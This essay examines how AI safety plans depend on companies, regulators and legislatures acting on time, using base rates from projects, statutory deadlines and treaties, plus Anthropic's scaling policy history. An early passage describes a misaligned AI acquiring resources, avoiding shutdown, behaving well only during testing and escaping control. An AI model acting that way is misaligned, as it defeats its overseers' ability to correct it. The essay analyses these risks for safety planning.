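# AI safety plans that depend on interventions institutions rarely deliver on time

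## What a safety plan assumes that institutions will do

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of its work is technical, but nearly every plan for surviving the arrival of very capable AI also includes steps that researchers cannot carry out themselves. For example, a company has to stop training a model when a test goes badly. A legislature has to pass a law, and a regulator has to be ready to enforce it, before the models it covers exist. These plans can be compared with how institutions have handled similar tasks, both in AI and in older fields.

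The plans are meant to guard against misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a modern AI model by reinforcing the outputs they like, and they have no dependable way to tell what goals it has learned. A wrong goal is a nuisance in a weak system but dangerous in one that plans better than people do. Such a system would have reason to acquire money and computing power, avoid being switched off, and behave well during testing, because these help with almost any goal. If people discovered the problem only after the system had escaped their control, they might never be able to correct it, so the safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

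### The plan of 2024

*Have we already lost?* (2026) looks back at one such plan. It is a series of short essays published in April 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field debates, by a researcher who had co-written an early proposal for company safety promises. The researcher acknowledges writing the essays quickly, but they are unusually useful because few people write down what their side was counting on and then check two years later.

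The plan, as the author understood it in mid-2024, began with buying time. Companies would publish if-then commitments, promises to take a stated safety measure, such as a pause, if a model reached a stated capability. Governments might also draw red lines of their own. As a fallback, which the plan's supporters liked much less, a safety-minded company could get months ahead of its closest competitors and spend that lead time on safety.

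The next step was to use the time to build AI systems strong enough to do research but not strong enough to be very dangerous, and to get useful work out of them. The methods for controlling these systems could be ad hoc. They had to work on models that might double or triple researchers' productivity, but it didn't matter much if they failed on stronger ones. Finally, people would use the AI systems' labour to develop technical and policy solutions for superintelligent AI. The author thinks this last step got the least effort, and that many people hoped to "wing it".

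Underneath lay four assumptions:

- Halting AI development outright was infeasible, but there might be enough political will (the willingness of governments and company leaders to bear costs for safety) for commitments that would bring a pause once the situation became truly dangerous.
- Human researchers had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI assistance.
- Fairly weak AI systems could do a great deal of useful work, even if the methods for extracting it did not carry over to stronger ones.
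- Researchers could state the technical problems precisely enough to hand them to AI systems that work well mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

Only the first of these is explicitly about institutions, but the rest of the plan depends on them too. Companies have to adopt commitments with real stopping conditions and honour them when the conditions are met. They then have to spend the time gained on safety research, which means using machine labour for safety rather than for the next model, just when the next model is worth most. Finally, companies and governments have to put the results into force.

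Each of those is a *delivery*, which means an institution does what a plan needs, in full and before it is needed. There are four *delivery outcomes*. If a plan needs a law requiring outside tests of dangerous models, that law may be in force when the first dangerous model is ready (on time) or take effect a year later (late). It may be in force but let the company choose its own tester and ignore the result (weakened), or it may never get out of committee (not delivered). A *critical assumption* is a delivery without which the plan fails. The company commitments of 2024 were not critical in this sense, because the plan had its fallback.

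### What had failed by 2026, and what had held

By April 2026 the author no longer expected voluntary commitments to hold. The original idea was that companies would halt development if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue if the fears proved overblown. Companies did adopt policies, but most were looser than the first, which came from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Many never mention ending a deployment. By April 2026 Anthropic had relaxed its own policy too. In the terms above, this was a weakened delivery.

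There was also less time than the plan had assumed. In March 2025, the evaluation group METR published a trend showing that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was growing exponentially. That growth had continued or sped up over the following year, and the author could no longer rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. Ambitious technical research, including interpretability (explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations), had mostly not succeeded. The US administration openly opposed "AI safety" and had made international cooperation harder. The safety community had put so much of its talent into Anthropic that, in the author's view, it no longer existed independently. One commenter called that an exaggeration and pointed to the many safety organisations other than Anthropic. Another thought it plausible for technical work but false for policy and public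 opinion.

*Have we already lost?* nevertheless concludes that the answer is no. Some of the reasons it gives had been true all along: hardly anyone with power over AI wants to die from it, the American public distrusts both AI and large technology companies, and most of the government AI safety institutes and company safety teams of 2024 still exist, many larger than before. Faster progress also helped in one way, because concrete dangers persuade people better than abstract arguments do. The example at the time was Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company was keeping from the public because of its ability to exploit software flaws.

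Two of the reasons were new. The first was that improvised, empirical alignment had kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. Models were still poor at acting covertly without much prompting, at least OpenAI's models stayed fairly honest in their written reasoning, and nobody had seen a model deliberately sabotage a lab's work. The second was that Anthropic, which many had expected to fall behind for lack of computing power, was now competitive with OpenAI.

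Institutions delivered very little of what is on this list. Public distrust of AI is an opinion, and institutions deliver something only when a legislature acts on it. The author concedes that the distrust comes from worries about electricity use and jobs, and a commenter doubted that policies built on those worries would reduce the risk of catastrophe at all. The good behaviour of current models comes from technical luck or skill, and no institution had promised it. The surviving institutes and teams come closest to something delivered, but continuing to exist is a low standard. Another suggestion was that European governments had grown readier to take drastic action against a reckless American project. A commenter asked which action they would take, and the commenter's own best candidate involved the Dutch equipment on which Taiwan's chipmakers depend.

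Anthropic's success matters most for the structure of the plan. It makes the fallback plausible again, since a company that may take the lead in AI development may also have months to spare. But Anthropic also pioneered the commitments, so both ways of buying time now depend on one organisation's finances and judgment.

A commenter on the first essay objected more basically that this was "the Constellation Plan", named after a research centre in Berkeley where many safety groups work, and not the plan of the whole field. The objection is fair. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community* (2026), Gabriel Alfour of the campaign group ControlAI describes a quite different approach, which is to go straight to lawmakers. He reports that the group briefed more than 150 of them in the UK in little more than a year, and that 112 came out in support of its campaign on binding regulation and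 the risk of extinction. *The Checklist* (2024), by a research lead at Anthropic, sets out the goals that Anthropic or a developer in a similar position would have to accomplish. *What's the short timeline plan?* judges that list and others like it insufficient for the stakes, but grants that their writers never intended them as complete plans. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) presents the AI Futures Project's programme as a wish list, without claiming that it is likely to happen. The programme describes the best course the project's forecasters could come up with and what would happen if people took it.

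The plans rely on different institutions, but each relies on at least one. ControlAI's support in Parliament is a real achievement and a step towards the binding law its plan requires, but Parliament has not yet passed that law.

### The arithmetic of joint and alternative deliveries

The following numbers are invented and serve only to show how the chances combine when a plan has several critical assumptions.

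Suppose a plan needs institutions to deliver four interventions on time, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving on time. The chance of getting all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Even if better institutions raised each chance to 90%, the plan would still fail about one time in three.

Alternative routes raise a plan's chance of success. If either of two independent routes would be enough, and each has a 30% chance of working, the plan fails only when both fail. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the plan succeeds 51% of the time.

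Both results change if the deliveries depend on a common cause, as institutions' deliveries usually do. Suppose the political climate is equally likely to be favourable or hostile, and each of the four deliveries has an 80% chance in a favourable climate and a 20% chance in a hostile one. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of getting all four rises to the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, about 21%. Suppose also that each of the two alternative routes has a 60% chance in a favourable climate and none in a hostile one. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops to 42%. In the extreme case, where all succeed or fail together, getting all four deliveries is as likely as getting one, and having a second route doesn't improve the odds.

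| | Independent | Shared political climate | Stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four deliveries, 50% each | 6% | 21% | 50% |
| At least one of two routes, 30% each | 51% | 42% | 30% |

Positive correlation, then, is good news for a plan that needs everything to go right and bad news for a plan that relies on backups. (It can also be negative. A company's voluntary pledge may convince a legislature that it needn't bother with a law, which hurts a plan that needs both.)

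The same issue comes up with technical safeguards. Developers who concede that no single alignment technique is certain to work often propose "defence in depth", which means using several layers of protection in the hope that one holds when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that extra layers help only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. They compare seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes to see how far the failures overlap. One could do the same for institutions by asking what could make a company's promise, a regulator's audit and a law all fail at once. A change of government might, or an economic race that puts anyone who delays at a disadvantage.

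A safety plan depends on institutions acting before their interventions are needed. Suppose an institution that has not yet acted has a 20% chance of acting in any given year. Its chance of acting is 89% within ten years (1 − 0.8¹⁰) but 49% within three. For four such institutions, independent of one another, the chance that all of them act is 63% within ten years and about 6% within three. An observer looking back after a decade would probably find that all four had acted, even though a plan that needed them within three years would almost certainly have failed. Faster AI progress also makes every intervention in the plan more likely to be late, because it leaves all the institutions less time to act, and *Have we already lost?* says that progress did speed up.

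It is harder for a plan to account for interventions that institutions deliver in weakened form. Asking for less may make sense. *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption* (Zeckhauser, 1981) develops a theory of policy choice in which the chance of adoption depends on who gains from a policy, who loses and by how much. It also examines ten pieces of environmental legislation for devices that spread the costs and benefits, such as phasing a measure in. Suppose one measure would remove half of a risk and has a 60% chance of adoption, while another would remove all of it but has only a 20% chance. The weaker measure is better on average, because it removes 30% of the risk rather than 20%. This reasoning holds only if half a measure does half the good. When the plan's assumption is critical, half a measure does no good, and only the stronger proposal is worth making.

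A lot depends on how many of the assumptions are critical, and *Success without dignity* argues that for AI takeover probably not many are. It describes an S-shaped curve relating effort to the odds of survival. Some pessimists think humanity is at the flat bottom of the curve, where an ordinary improvement changes almost nothing. The essay places us further up, where "every bit of improvement in the situation helps our odds", and holds that luck could be enough. If that is right, a weakened law or a late audit still helps, and it is wrong to multiply four probabilities as if the plan needed every assumption to hold. But how much a partly kept promise helps also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody knows yet.

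### The multiple-stage objection

There is a standard reply to calculations like the 6% above. In Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, it has a memorable example.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, discussed the forecast, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

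Yudkowsky finds three mistakes in most arguments of this type. First, people multiply the probability of each stage as it looks today, instead of its probability given that every earlier stage has happened. Those earlier stages would have surprised them, and they rarely imagine how much that would change their minds. Second, they forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. Third, they avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages and asking for a number at each, which tempts motivated sceptics to list more.

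The essay also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chances that cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of later revival, will work. Kaufman's reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), holds up fairly well. Kaufman had made every stage conditional on the earlier ones, saw only one serious path to revival, and had wanted cryonics to work. A first version did contain too many catch-all "other" categories, but Kaufman had since corrected it. Kaufman also grants that it is very hard to properly imagine the surprising world in which the earlier stages have succeeded. But breaking a large, uncertain outcome into steps helps against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar past projects did. Businesses routinely do this to estimate how many website visitors will become customers, and Kaufman says they do much better that way than by guessing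 the total.

That last example is a good one, but it depends on having many cases to count. A business can count how many visitors go from one page to the next, but nobody has observed many AI companies deciding whether to pause.

Political scientists had much the same argument decades earlier. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's book *Implementation* likened carrying out a public programme to multiplying the probabilities of its steps, which paradoxically made it seem surprising that any federal programme succeeded. *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (Bowen, 1982) added conditional probabilities and alternative routes, and reached a much more optimistic conclusion. This approach also helps explain why officials persist after a refusal, bundle several approvals into one, start bandwagons, or scale the policy down. In the earlier invented example, one extra independent try at each of four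 50% steps raises the chance of passing each step to 75%, and the whole plan's chance of success from 6% to 32%. Bundling the four approvals into two instead gives 25%.

Two of these tactics have drawbacks for a safety plan. Trying again takes time, so a policy that was first refused may be delivered late, and cutting a policy down weakens it.

Conditioning on earlier success can also make an estimate too optimistic. If companies adopt safety commitments, that is some evidence of political will, and it should raise the estimate that they will honour them. But adopting a commitment is much easier than stopping a profitable project, so the first success is weaker evidence of the second than it would be if the two were equally hard. The 2024 plan went roughly this way, with many policies published and then little confidence that they would hold. Listing alternative routes to success can also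 inflate an estimate. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, by TFD, describes the reverse of the error Yudkowsky complained about, in which someone lists many ways for something to happen, overrates each one slightly, and gets a high total probability. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one works, but if the true figure for each is 5%, the chance is 40%.

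Multiplying the probabilities is still correct when every stage is required and each probability is conditional on the stages before it. The weak point is the probabilities themselves. The 50% figures above have no empirical basis, and Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the Pressman–Wildavsky model and concluded the same about its estimates. Alexander also concluded that the model fitted only one special case of how programmes are carried out.

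Better figures have to come from a *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurred in past cases of the same kind. The field often collects a different kind of evidence. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), for example, interviewed safety researchers about what would have prevented a catastrophe, and sought answers based as far as possible on their own models of the world. A base rate doesn't depend on the inner workings of the plan, but it does depend on which past cases are counted, known as the *reference class*. There is usually more than one candidate. A company's promise to pause could be grouped with all voluntary pledges by industry, with AI companies' safety pledges, or with promises to give up revenue while competitors carry on. The last class resembles the case most closely but probably has the fewest examples. People who already like or dislike a plan will be tempted to choose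 the class that supports their view.

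## How often projects, legal deadlines, recommendations and treaties deliver

Researchers have measured how often people and institutions keep several kinds of promise, from a student's forecast to a regulator's legal deadline. The rates range from 0.5% to nearly 80%, partly because reliability really differs and partly because the studies counted different things as success.

### Forecasts about one's own work

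The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the classic account of the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US military's research agency. They noticed that scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, even after many failures to keep to a schedule. Wishful thinking explains part of this, but people often make the same error even when it brings a penalty.

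Kahneman and Tversky attribute underestimates of how long projects take to an "internal approach", in which people think through the steps of the project in front of them. A building will be ready on time if the materials arrive, the workers don't strike and the weather holds, and each of those is likely. But if twenty independent things could go wrong, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Adding a margin for delay rarely fixes this, because people start from the original date and don't move far enough from it. Kahneman and Tversky recommend asking instead how long such projects usually take.

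*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) compared predicted and actual submission dates for 37 psychology students finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. The students' best guess averaged 33.9 days. They took 55.5 on average, a figure that excludes four who still hadn't finished when the researchers stopped keeping records two semesters later. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had predicted. The students had also predicted a date assuming everything went as badly as it possibly could, and only 48.7% finished by then.

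Students who predicted a longer wait usually took longer (the correlation was 0.77), so the predictions were good for ranking the students but bad for telling when any of them would finish. In another of the experiments, the optimism disappeared when the researchers had people connect relevant past experience with the task at hand. Having the experience was not enough, because people blamed their earlier delays on one-off outside causes. When they predicted somebody else's finishing date, they predicted a later date than the actual one. *Backward planning* reviews later studies that found the same optimism about people's own tasks at home, at university and at work.

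The sample was only thirty-seven students, and findings about theses may not apply to government programmes. Buehler and colleagues also observed in passing that people who miss their own predictions still tend to meet important deadlines, which may be more useful for institutions. In a classroom survey, students said they had finished 68% of past projects later than they expected, and 73% on the day of the deadline. A company's internal schedule for a safety project is a prediction of this kind, whereas a legislature writes a date into a statute in the hope that it will work as a deadline.

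### Large projects

Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher at Oxford and Copenhagen, compiled the best-known collection of project outcomes. It is not freely accessible, but his co-author Dan Gardner gives the main results in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023). Of more than 16,000 projects, a little under half finished on budget, and about 8.5% finished both on budget and on time. Only 0.5% did both and also produced the benefits their planners promised, according to Thought Economics' *Only 8.5% of projects meet or exceed their time and budget*.

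A project counts toward the 0.5% only if it meets all three targets in full, so a bridge that opens a week late counts as a failure, the same as one that nobody finishes. For transport projects, "benefits" means first-year traffic compared with the forecast. The 0.5% therefore measures how often planners' promises come true in full, and is weak evidence of how many projects were worth building. In a safety plan, that strict standard makes sense only for critical assumptions.

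Results differ enormously by type of project. Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2024), in *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024*, list the cost records of 25 types, of which these are six:

| Project type | Projects | Average cost overrun | On or under budget | Overrun above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% | 78% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% | 55% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% | 18% |
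| Rail | 540 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| Road | 2,250 | 16% | 42% | 9% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 61% | 0% |

IT projects make up 46% of the full list. Averaged over all 25 types, 48% of projects came in on or under budget, which is consistent with Gardner's "little under half". Without the IT projects, the share is 39%, so the overall rate depends partly on which projects the researchers could collect.

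Most of the projects in the IT row kept to their budgets, but a few very large overruns raised the average overrun to 73%. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) also found that the most common overrun was around zero, while the actual cost averaged 1.8 times the estimate. In the worst case, a small software job with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. A hundred IT projects will therefore probably cost far more in total than budgeted, even though a typical one stays close to its budget.

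Olympic organisers, by contrast, have opened every Games on time except Tokyo 2020, which was delayed by a pandemic, but they have overspent at every Games with usable figures. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suggest that because the date and programme are fixed, organisers can respond to trouble only by spending more. An AI audit with a fixed release date may not have that option, since money can't always buy more testing in the same week. When it can't, auditors have to deliver a less thorough audit.

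Higher spending doesn't usually buy more than the planners promised, either. Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (2021) summarises a comparison of costs and benefits by Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester. On average, planners underestimated costs and overestimated benefits in every category, and categories with large cost overruns tended to have large benefit shortfalls too. Some governments now add an official correction for optimism to their estimates.

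### Deadlines in law

A law often leaves the details to an agency and tells it to write the rules by a certain date. Much AI legislation would work this way. The best general count for the US, *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015), covers more than 4,320 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014, about 2,700 of them with usable dates. Agencies met between 46% and 51%, depending on which deadlines are included. The count is generous because agencies reported their own due dates, temporary rules counted as finished ones, and Atherley gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when a date was vague. Narrower counts vary more. Agencies missed 47% of their deadlines under the 2010 health care law. A 2012 report by the advocacy group Public Citizen on 159 regulations with deadlines in 2011 found that agencies had missed 78%.

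Agencies met nearly 80% of the deadlines that courts set. Atherley attributes this partly to enforcement. When an agency ignores a deadline set by Congress, often nobody has the legal standing to sue, and Congress's main remedy is to pass another law. Congress can also write a hammer clause into the original law, which imposes a consequence if the agency misses the deadline. Another likely reason is that judges often set the date after the agency has explained what it can manage.

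Gersen and O'Connell's *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) found that statutory deadlines speed agencies up only modestly. By their figures, quoted in Wu's *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (2025), agencies finished an average of 386 days late, and 508 days late for significant rules. Agencies under a deadline also made more use of interim rules, which depart from the usual process of public comment, and Gersen and O'Connell warn that deadlines may lower the quality of decisions.

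The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has the most closely studied record. In 1990 Congress overhauled the Clean Air Act and gave the agency hundreds of new duties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed three major parts of the law in *Clean Air Act* (2005). The deadlines for 338 required actions had passed. The EPA had completed 37 of them on time (11%) and 256 late (76%), and had not completed the other 45 (13%). The late actions were about two years late on average, and those for the acid rain programme averaged about 15 months late.

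By then the EPA had missed 89% of its deadlines, but it had completed 404 (89%) of the 452 actions that these parts of the law required, with or without a deadline. GAO thought the deadlines had still been important because they gave the agency a structure to work to.

Other counts for the EPA are about as bad or worse. Government Executive's *EPA implementation of air toxics program inadequate* (2006) reports a GAO audit of the toxic-emissions programme, which overlaps with the one above. Of the 303 requirements that had fallen due, the EPA had met 12 on schedule, or 4%. *EPA's Missed Deadlines Causing Widespread Dysfunction* reports a review of more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation. The review found that the agency had missed 84% of them, by an average of 4.3 years.

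EPA officials blamed the delays on long consultations, the number of new duties and lawsuits over earlier rules, which occupied the staff who should have been writing the next ones. Congress is also partly to blame for setting unrealistic deadlines. By Wu's account, the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, called for more than 400 rules within one year, and agencies had written only 224 of them by May 2023. Atherley notes that many laws require action within two years, although an agency typically needs one to two years just to finalise a rule it has already proposed. The rate of missed deadlines therefore partly reflects legislators' underestimates of how long rules take. A more realistic deadline in an AI law would make a missed deadline less likely, but it wouldn't produce the rule any sooner.

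All of these counts cover laws that set a deadline. Yackee and Yackee (2016) looked at how often agencies use a power to regulate at all, and found that only about 40% of authorisations led to binding rules. Agencies were more likely to issue a rule when Congress had required one.

### Recommendations and treaties

GAO's recommendations are not binding, but they are carried out much more often than statutory deadlines are met. By January 2026 federal agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, according to Legis1. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that, of the 2,148 items GAO had recommended since 2011 on overlapping and duplicated programmes, Congress and the agencies had fully carried out 72% and partly carried out another 5% by March 2026.

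GAO's record does not show that advice works better than law. GAO chooses what to recommend, and much of it is a change in procedure that requires little from the agency and has no organised opponents. GAO also lets agencies comment on drafts, follows up afterwards, and decides whether they have complied. Five years is also a long time to wait. Recommendations on expensive or sensitive subjects can stall. NASA, for example, made no progress in a year on four that GAO considered priorities, including one on disclosing the costs of its Moon programme.

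*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman et al., 2022) provides the broadest evidence on treaties. It gathered 224 studies that tried to measure treaties' effects and combined the results of the 82 strongest. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature within negotiators' control that showed promise of making these less effective kinds work better.

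The study estimates the average effects of treaties, not the percentage that worked, so its result isn't a success rate like the others. It also covers only treaties that somebody had studied. An average can also hide a great success, such as the treaty that protected the ozone layer, which is in the environmental group.

### Positive train control

Positive train control automatically brakes a train if the driver passes a stop signal or goes too fast. Its introduction in the United States shows how much the measured delay depends on when one starts counting.

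In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but can only make recommendations, called for automatic train control the following year and repeated the call for decades. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran through a red signal while its driver was texting and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Less than five weeks later, Congress passed a law requiring automatic train control by 31 December 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

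As that date approached, most railroads were far from ready. Several warned that they would stop carrying passengers and chemicals rather than break the law, so enforcing the deadline looked worse than extending it. In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that had made enough progress. On 29 December 2020 the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was operating on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it.

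| What counts as the promise | Due date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The safety board's call of 1970 | None | Done after 50 years |
| The law of 2008 | 31 December 2015 | Five years late |
| The extension of 2015, main deadline | 31 December 2018 | Two years late |
| The extension of 2015, last permitted date | 31 December 2020 | Two days early |

All four rows are accurate. The case could appear in one study as a recommendation that the industry ignored for decades and in another as a deadline met. It could also be left out altogether, because Atherley excluded deadlines wherever Congress had approved the delay. That is reasonable in a study of whether agencies obey the law, but it removes cases like this one.

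The due dates don't show when people needed the system. The safety board has counted more than 150 accidents since 1969 that it would have prevented, which killed more than 300 people. Eight people died when a train took a curve too fast in Philadelphia in May 2015, seven months before the original deadline. Three died in a similar derailment at DuPont, Washington, in December 2017, after the original deadline and before the extended one. The system was late on every row of the table, but it was still worth having in 2020 because train crews will keep missing signals. A safeguard against losing control of an AI system might not help if it arrives late, because the first loss of control could be permanent.

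### Choosing a reference class

If Congress orders a regulator to write testing rules for frontier models within a year, the general record of statutory deadlines suggests about a 50% chance that the rules will arrive on time, while the EPA's record on the Clean Air Act suggests 11%. If the law only allows the regulator to write rules, a better starting point is the share of rules that agencies ever write, about 40%, and the chance of having the rules within a year must be lower than that.

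Kahneman and Tversky saw from the start that it is difficult to choose which past cases to compare with a new one. A broad class has plenty of cases, but they may be too different from one another to compare. A narrow class resembles the new case better but may have few examples, and the new case may fall outside their range. Studies of large projects have used both narrow and broad classes. *Geographical Variation in Project Cost Performance* (2013) found average overruns of 20% for roads, 30% for bridges and 34% for rail, and concluded that the three shouldn't be pooled. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) had few waste stores and pooled them with other nuclear projects, after checking that the two groups had similar cost overruns up to 300%. Checking before pooling is good practice, but it requires at least some past cases of the new kind.

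Kahneman and Tversky point out that two technologies may have nothing in common in their costs and still be comparable in the percentage by which they exceed their budgets, because that percentage depends on how realistic planners are. Similarly, nobody knows how long it takes to write good rules for frontier models, but there is decent evidence on how far agencies overrun their deadlines. For significant rules, the overrun is 508 days, or about 17 months, and AI companies release several new models in that time.

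A forecaster can adjust the class average using the 1977 procedure, which moves it towards the expert's own estimate by a fraction that depends on how well such estimates have predicted outcomes before. If the average delay is 17 months, an official who knows the project expects 3, and the correlation between such estimates and outcomes is 0.5, the corrected forecast is 10 months. If there is no record of how accurate the estimates are, the forecast should stay close to 17 months.

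The historical record also leaves out some successes. Nobody investigates the accident that a rule prevented, and officials who quietly fix a problem early may leave nothing for a researcher to count. This makes institutions look worse than they are. Laws that follow disasters bias the record the other way, because by then the danger is obvious and the public is angry. Congress gave the Coast Guard one year to write standards for monitoring the tanks of oil tankers after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, and the rail law followed the Chatsworth crash. The AI measures that matter most are supposed to come before the first catastrophe, so they will often lack that pressure.

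With those cautions, some of the rates can fairly serve as starting points:

| AI measure | Closest past cases | Starting point | Reason to adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator writes technical rules by a date in law | US statutory deadlines | 46–51% on time, or 11% if the law creates hundreds of duties at once | Lower for new and contested subjects, higher under a court order |
| A company makes a cheap change that outside evaluators suggest | GAO recommendations | 77% after five years | Lower if the evaluators lack GAO's access and can't keep checking |
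| A company completes a large engineering project for safety, such as a secure data centre | Large projects | 8.5% on budget and on time | Higher if the company has built many similar ones |
| Governments agree to limit dangerous AI development | Treaties outside trade and finance | Usually little of the intended effect | Better with enforcement |

I would put most weight on the first row, where the task is nearly the same and only the subject is new.

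 The task there is to write and publish a rule, which agencies have done thousands of times.

Delivery rates for research are harder to estimate. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, calls comparison with past projects "a fairly reliable way to fix" optimistic schedules, but only when the new work is broadly similar to them. Kahneman and Tversky used the date of an effective cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant past data. A plan that needs a scientific breakthrough by a certain year is closer to that example than to a road or a regulation, so applying the 8.5% figure for large projects to it would give false precision.

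None of these counts includes anything like a promise to pause. A company that stops training its best model may lose customers, investors and staff to competitors that continue. The railroads had to buy expensive equipment but kept running trains, and an agency that follows an auditor's advice doesn't lose work to a rival. The most direct evidence on whether AI companies would keep a promise to pause is how they have handled the commitments they have already made.

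## Company promises to pause, to test and to fund safety work

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first company policy built on if-then commitments, in September 2023. It has since revised the policy eight times and logged the changes, so outsiders can follow in unusual detail what happened to its promise to pause.

### The promise of 2023

When Anthropic wrote the policy, its models could do little more than chat. The company expected later models to bring dangers it couldn't yet describe, so it based its safeguards on what a model could do. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would have to add stricter protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model). If the protection wasn't ready in time, Anthropic would pause development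 and deployment until it was.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, modelled loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023 and ASL-3 to the more dangerous models the company expected next. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and above largely undefined on purpose and hoped to fill them in once it knew more. It had also promised to write the tests for each level by the time it had a model at the level below. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that the company dropped this promise in March 2025, because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025.

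The promise also had an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional. But the second version's condition would be easy to meet in a close race with less careful companies.

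### What Anthropic hoped the policy would do

Anthropic expected the policy to act as a "forcing function" inside the company, because staff would hurry to finish certain safeguards if a model couldn't launch without them. It also hoped that other companies would copy the policy and that the copies would become industry standards or laws.

Anthropic thought that a model crossing a threshold would be public evidence. The company would add its own safeguards, then use what it had learned to persuade other companies and governments to act too. It already suspected that it could not meet the highest levels of safeguards alone, since they might require protecting a model from the best-funded spies in the world. It hoped that by the time it reached those levels, everyone would see the danger and governments would coordinate.

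At the highest levels, Anthropic's promise therefore assumed that governments would act first, because otherwise the company could keep it only by pausing for a very long time.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) denies that a voluntary pause was ever a main aim of responsible scaling policies. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023, later joined Anthropic, and led the work on version 3.0 of its policy. He says the aims were to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to reach some agreement on the risks. METR's original proposal suggested that a careful company might keep developing AI if others did. So at least one designer of these policies didn't expect them to produce the pause that some people were counting on.

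### How the policy did before 2026

After the first year, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its own compliance and reported a few small failures on the policy's web page. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six because, it said, rushing made the tests worse. That is plausible, but it also means the company responded to a missed deadline by doubling the time allowed.

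The ASL-3 safeguards were the policy's biggest success. Anthropic activated them in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its newest model would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Getting them to work required many people who had other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products without making those products slow or expensive, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partner companies that sell access to the models had to run the same checks. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached this level of protection without the policy, though he is unsure whether it was worth the effort.

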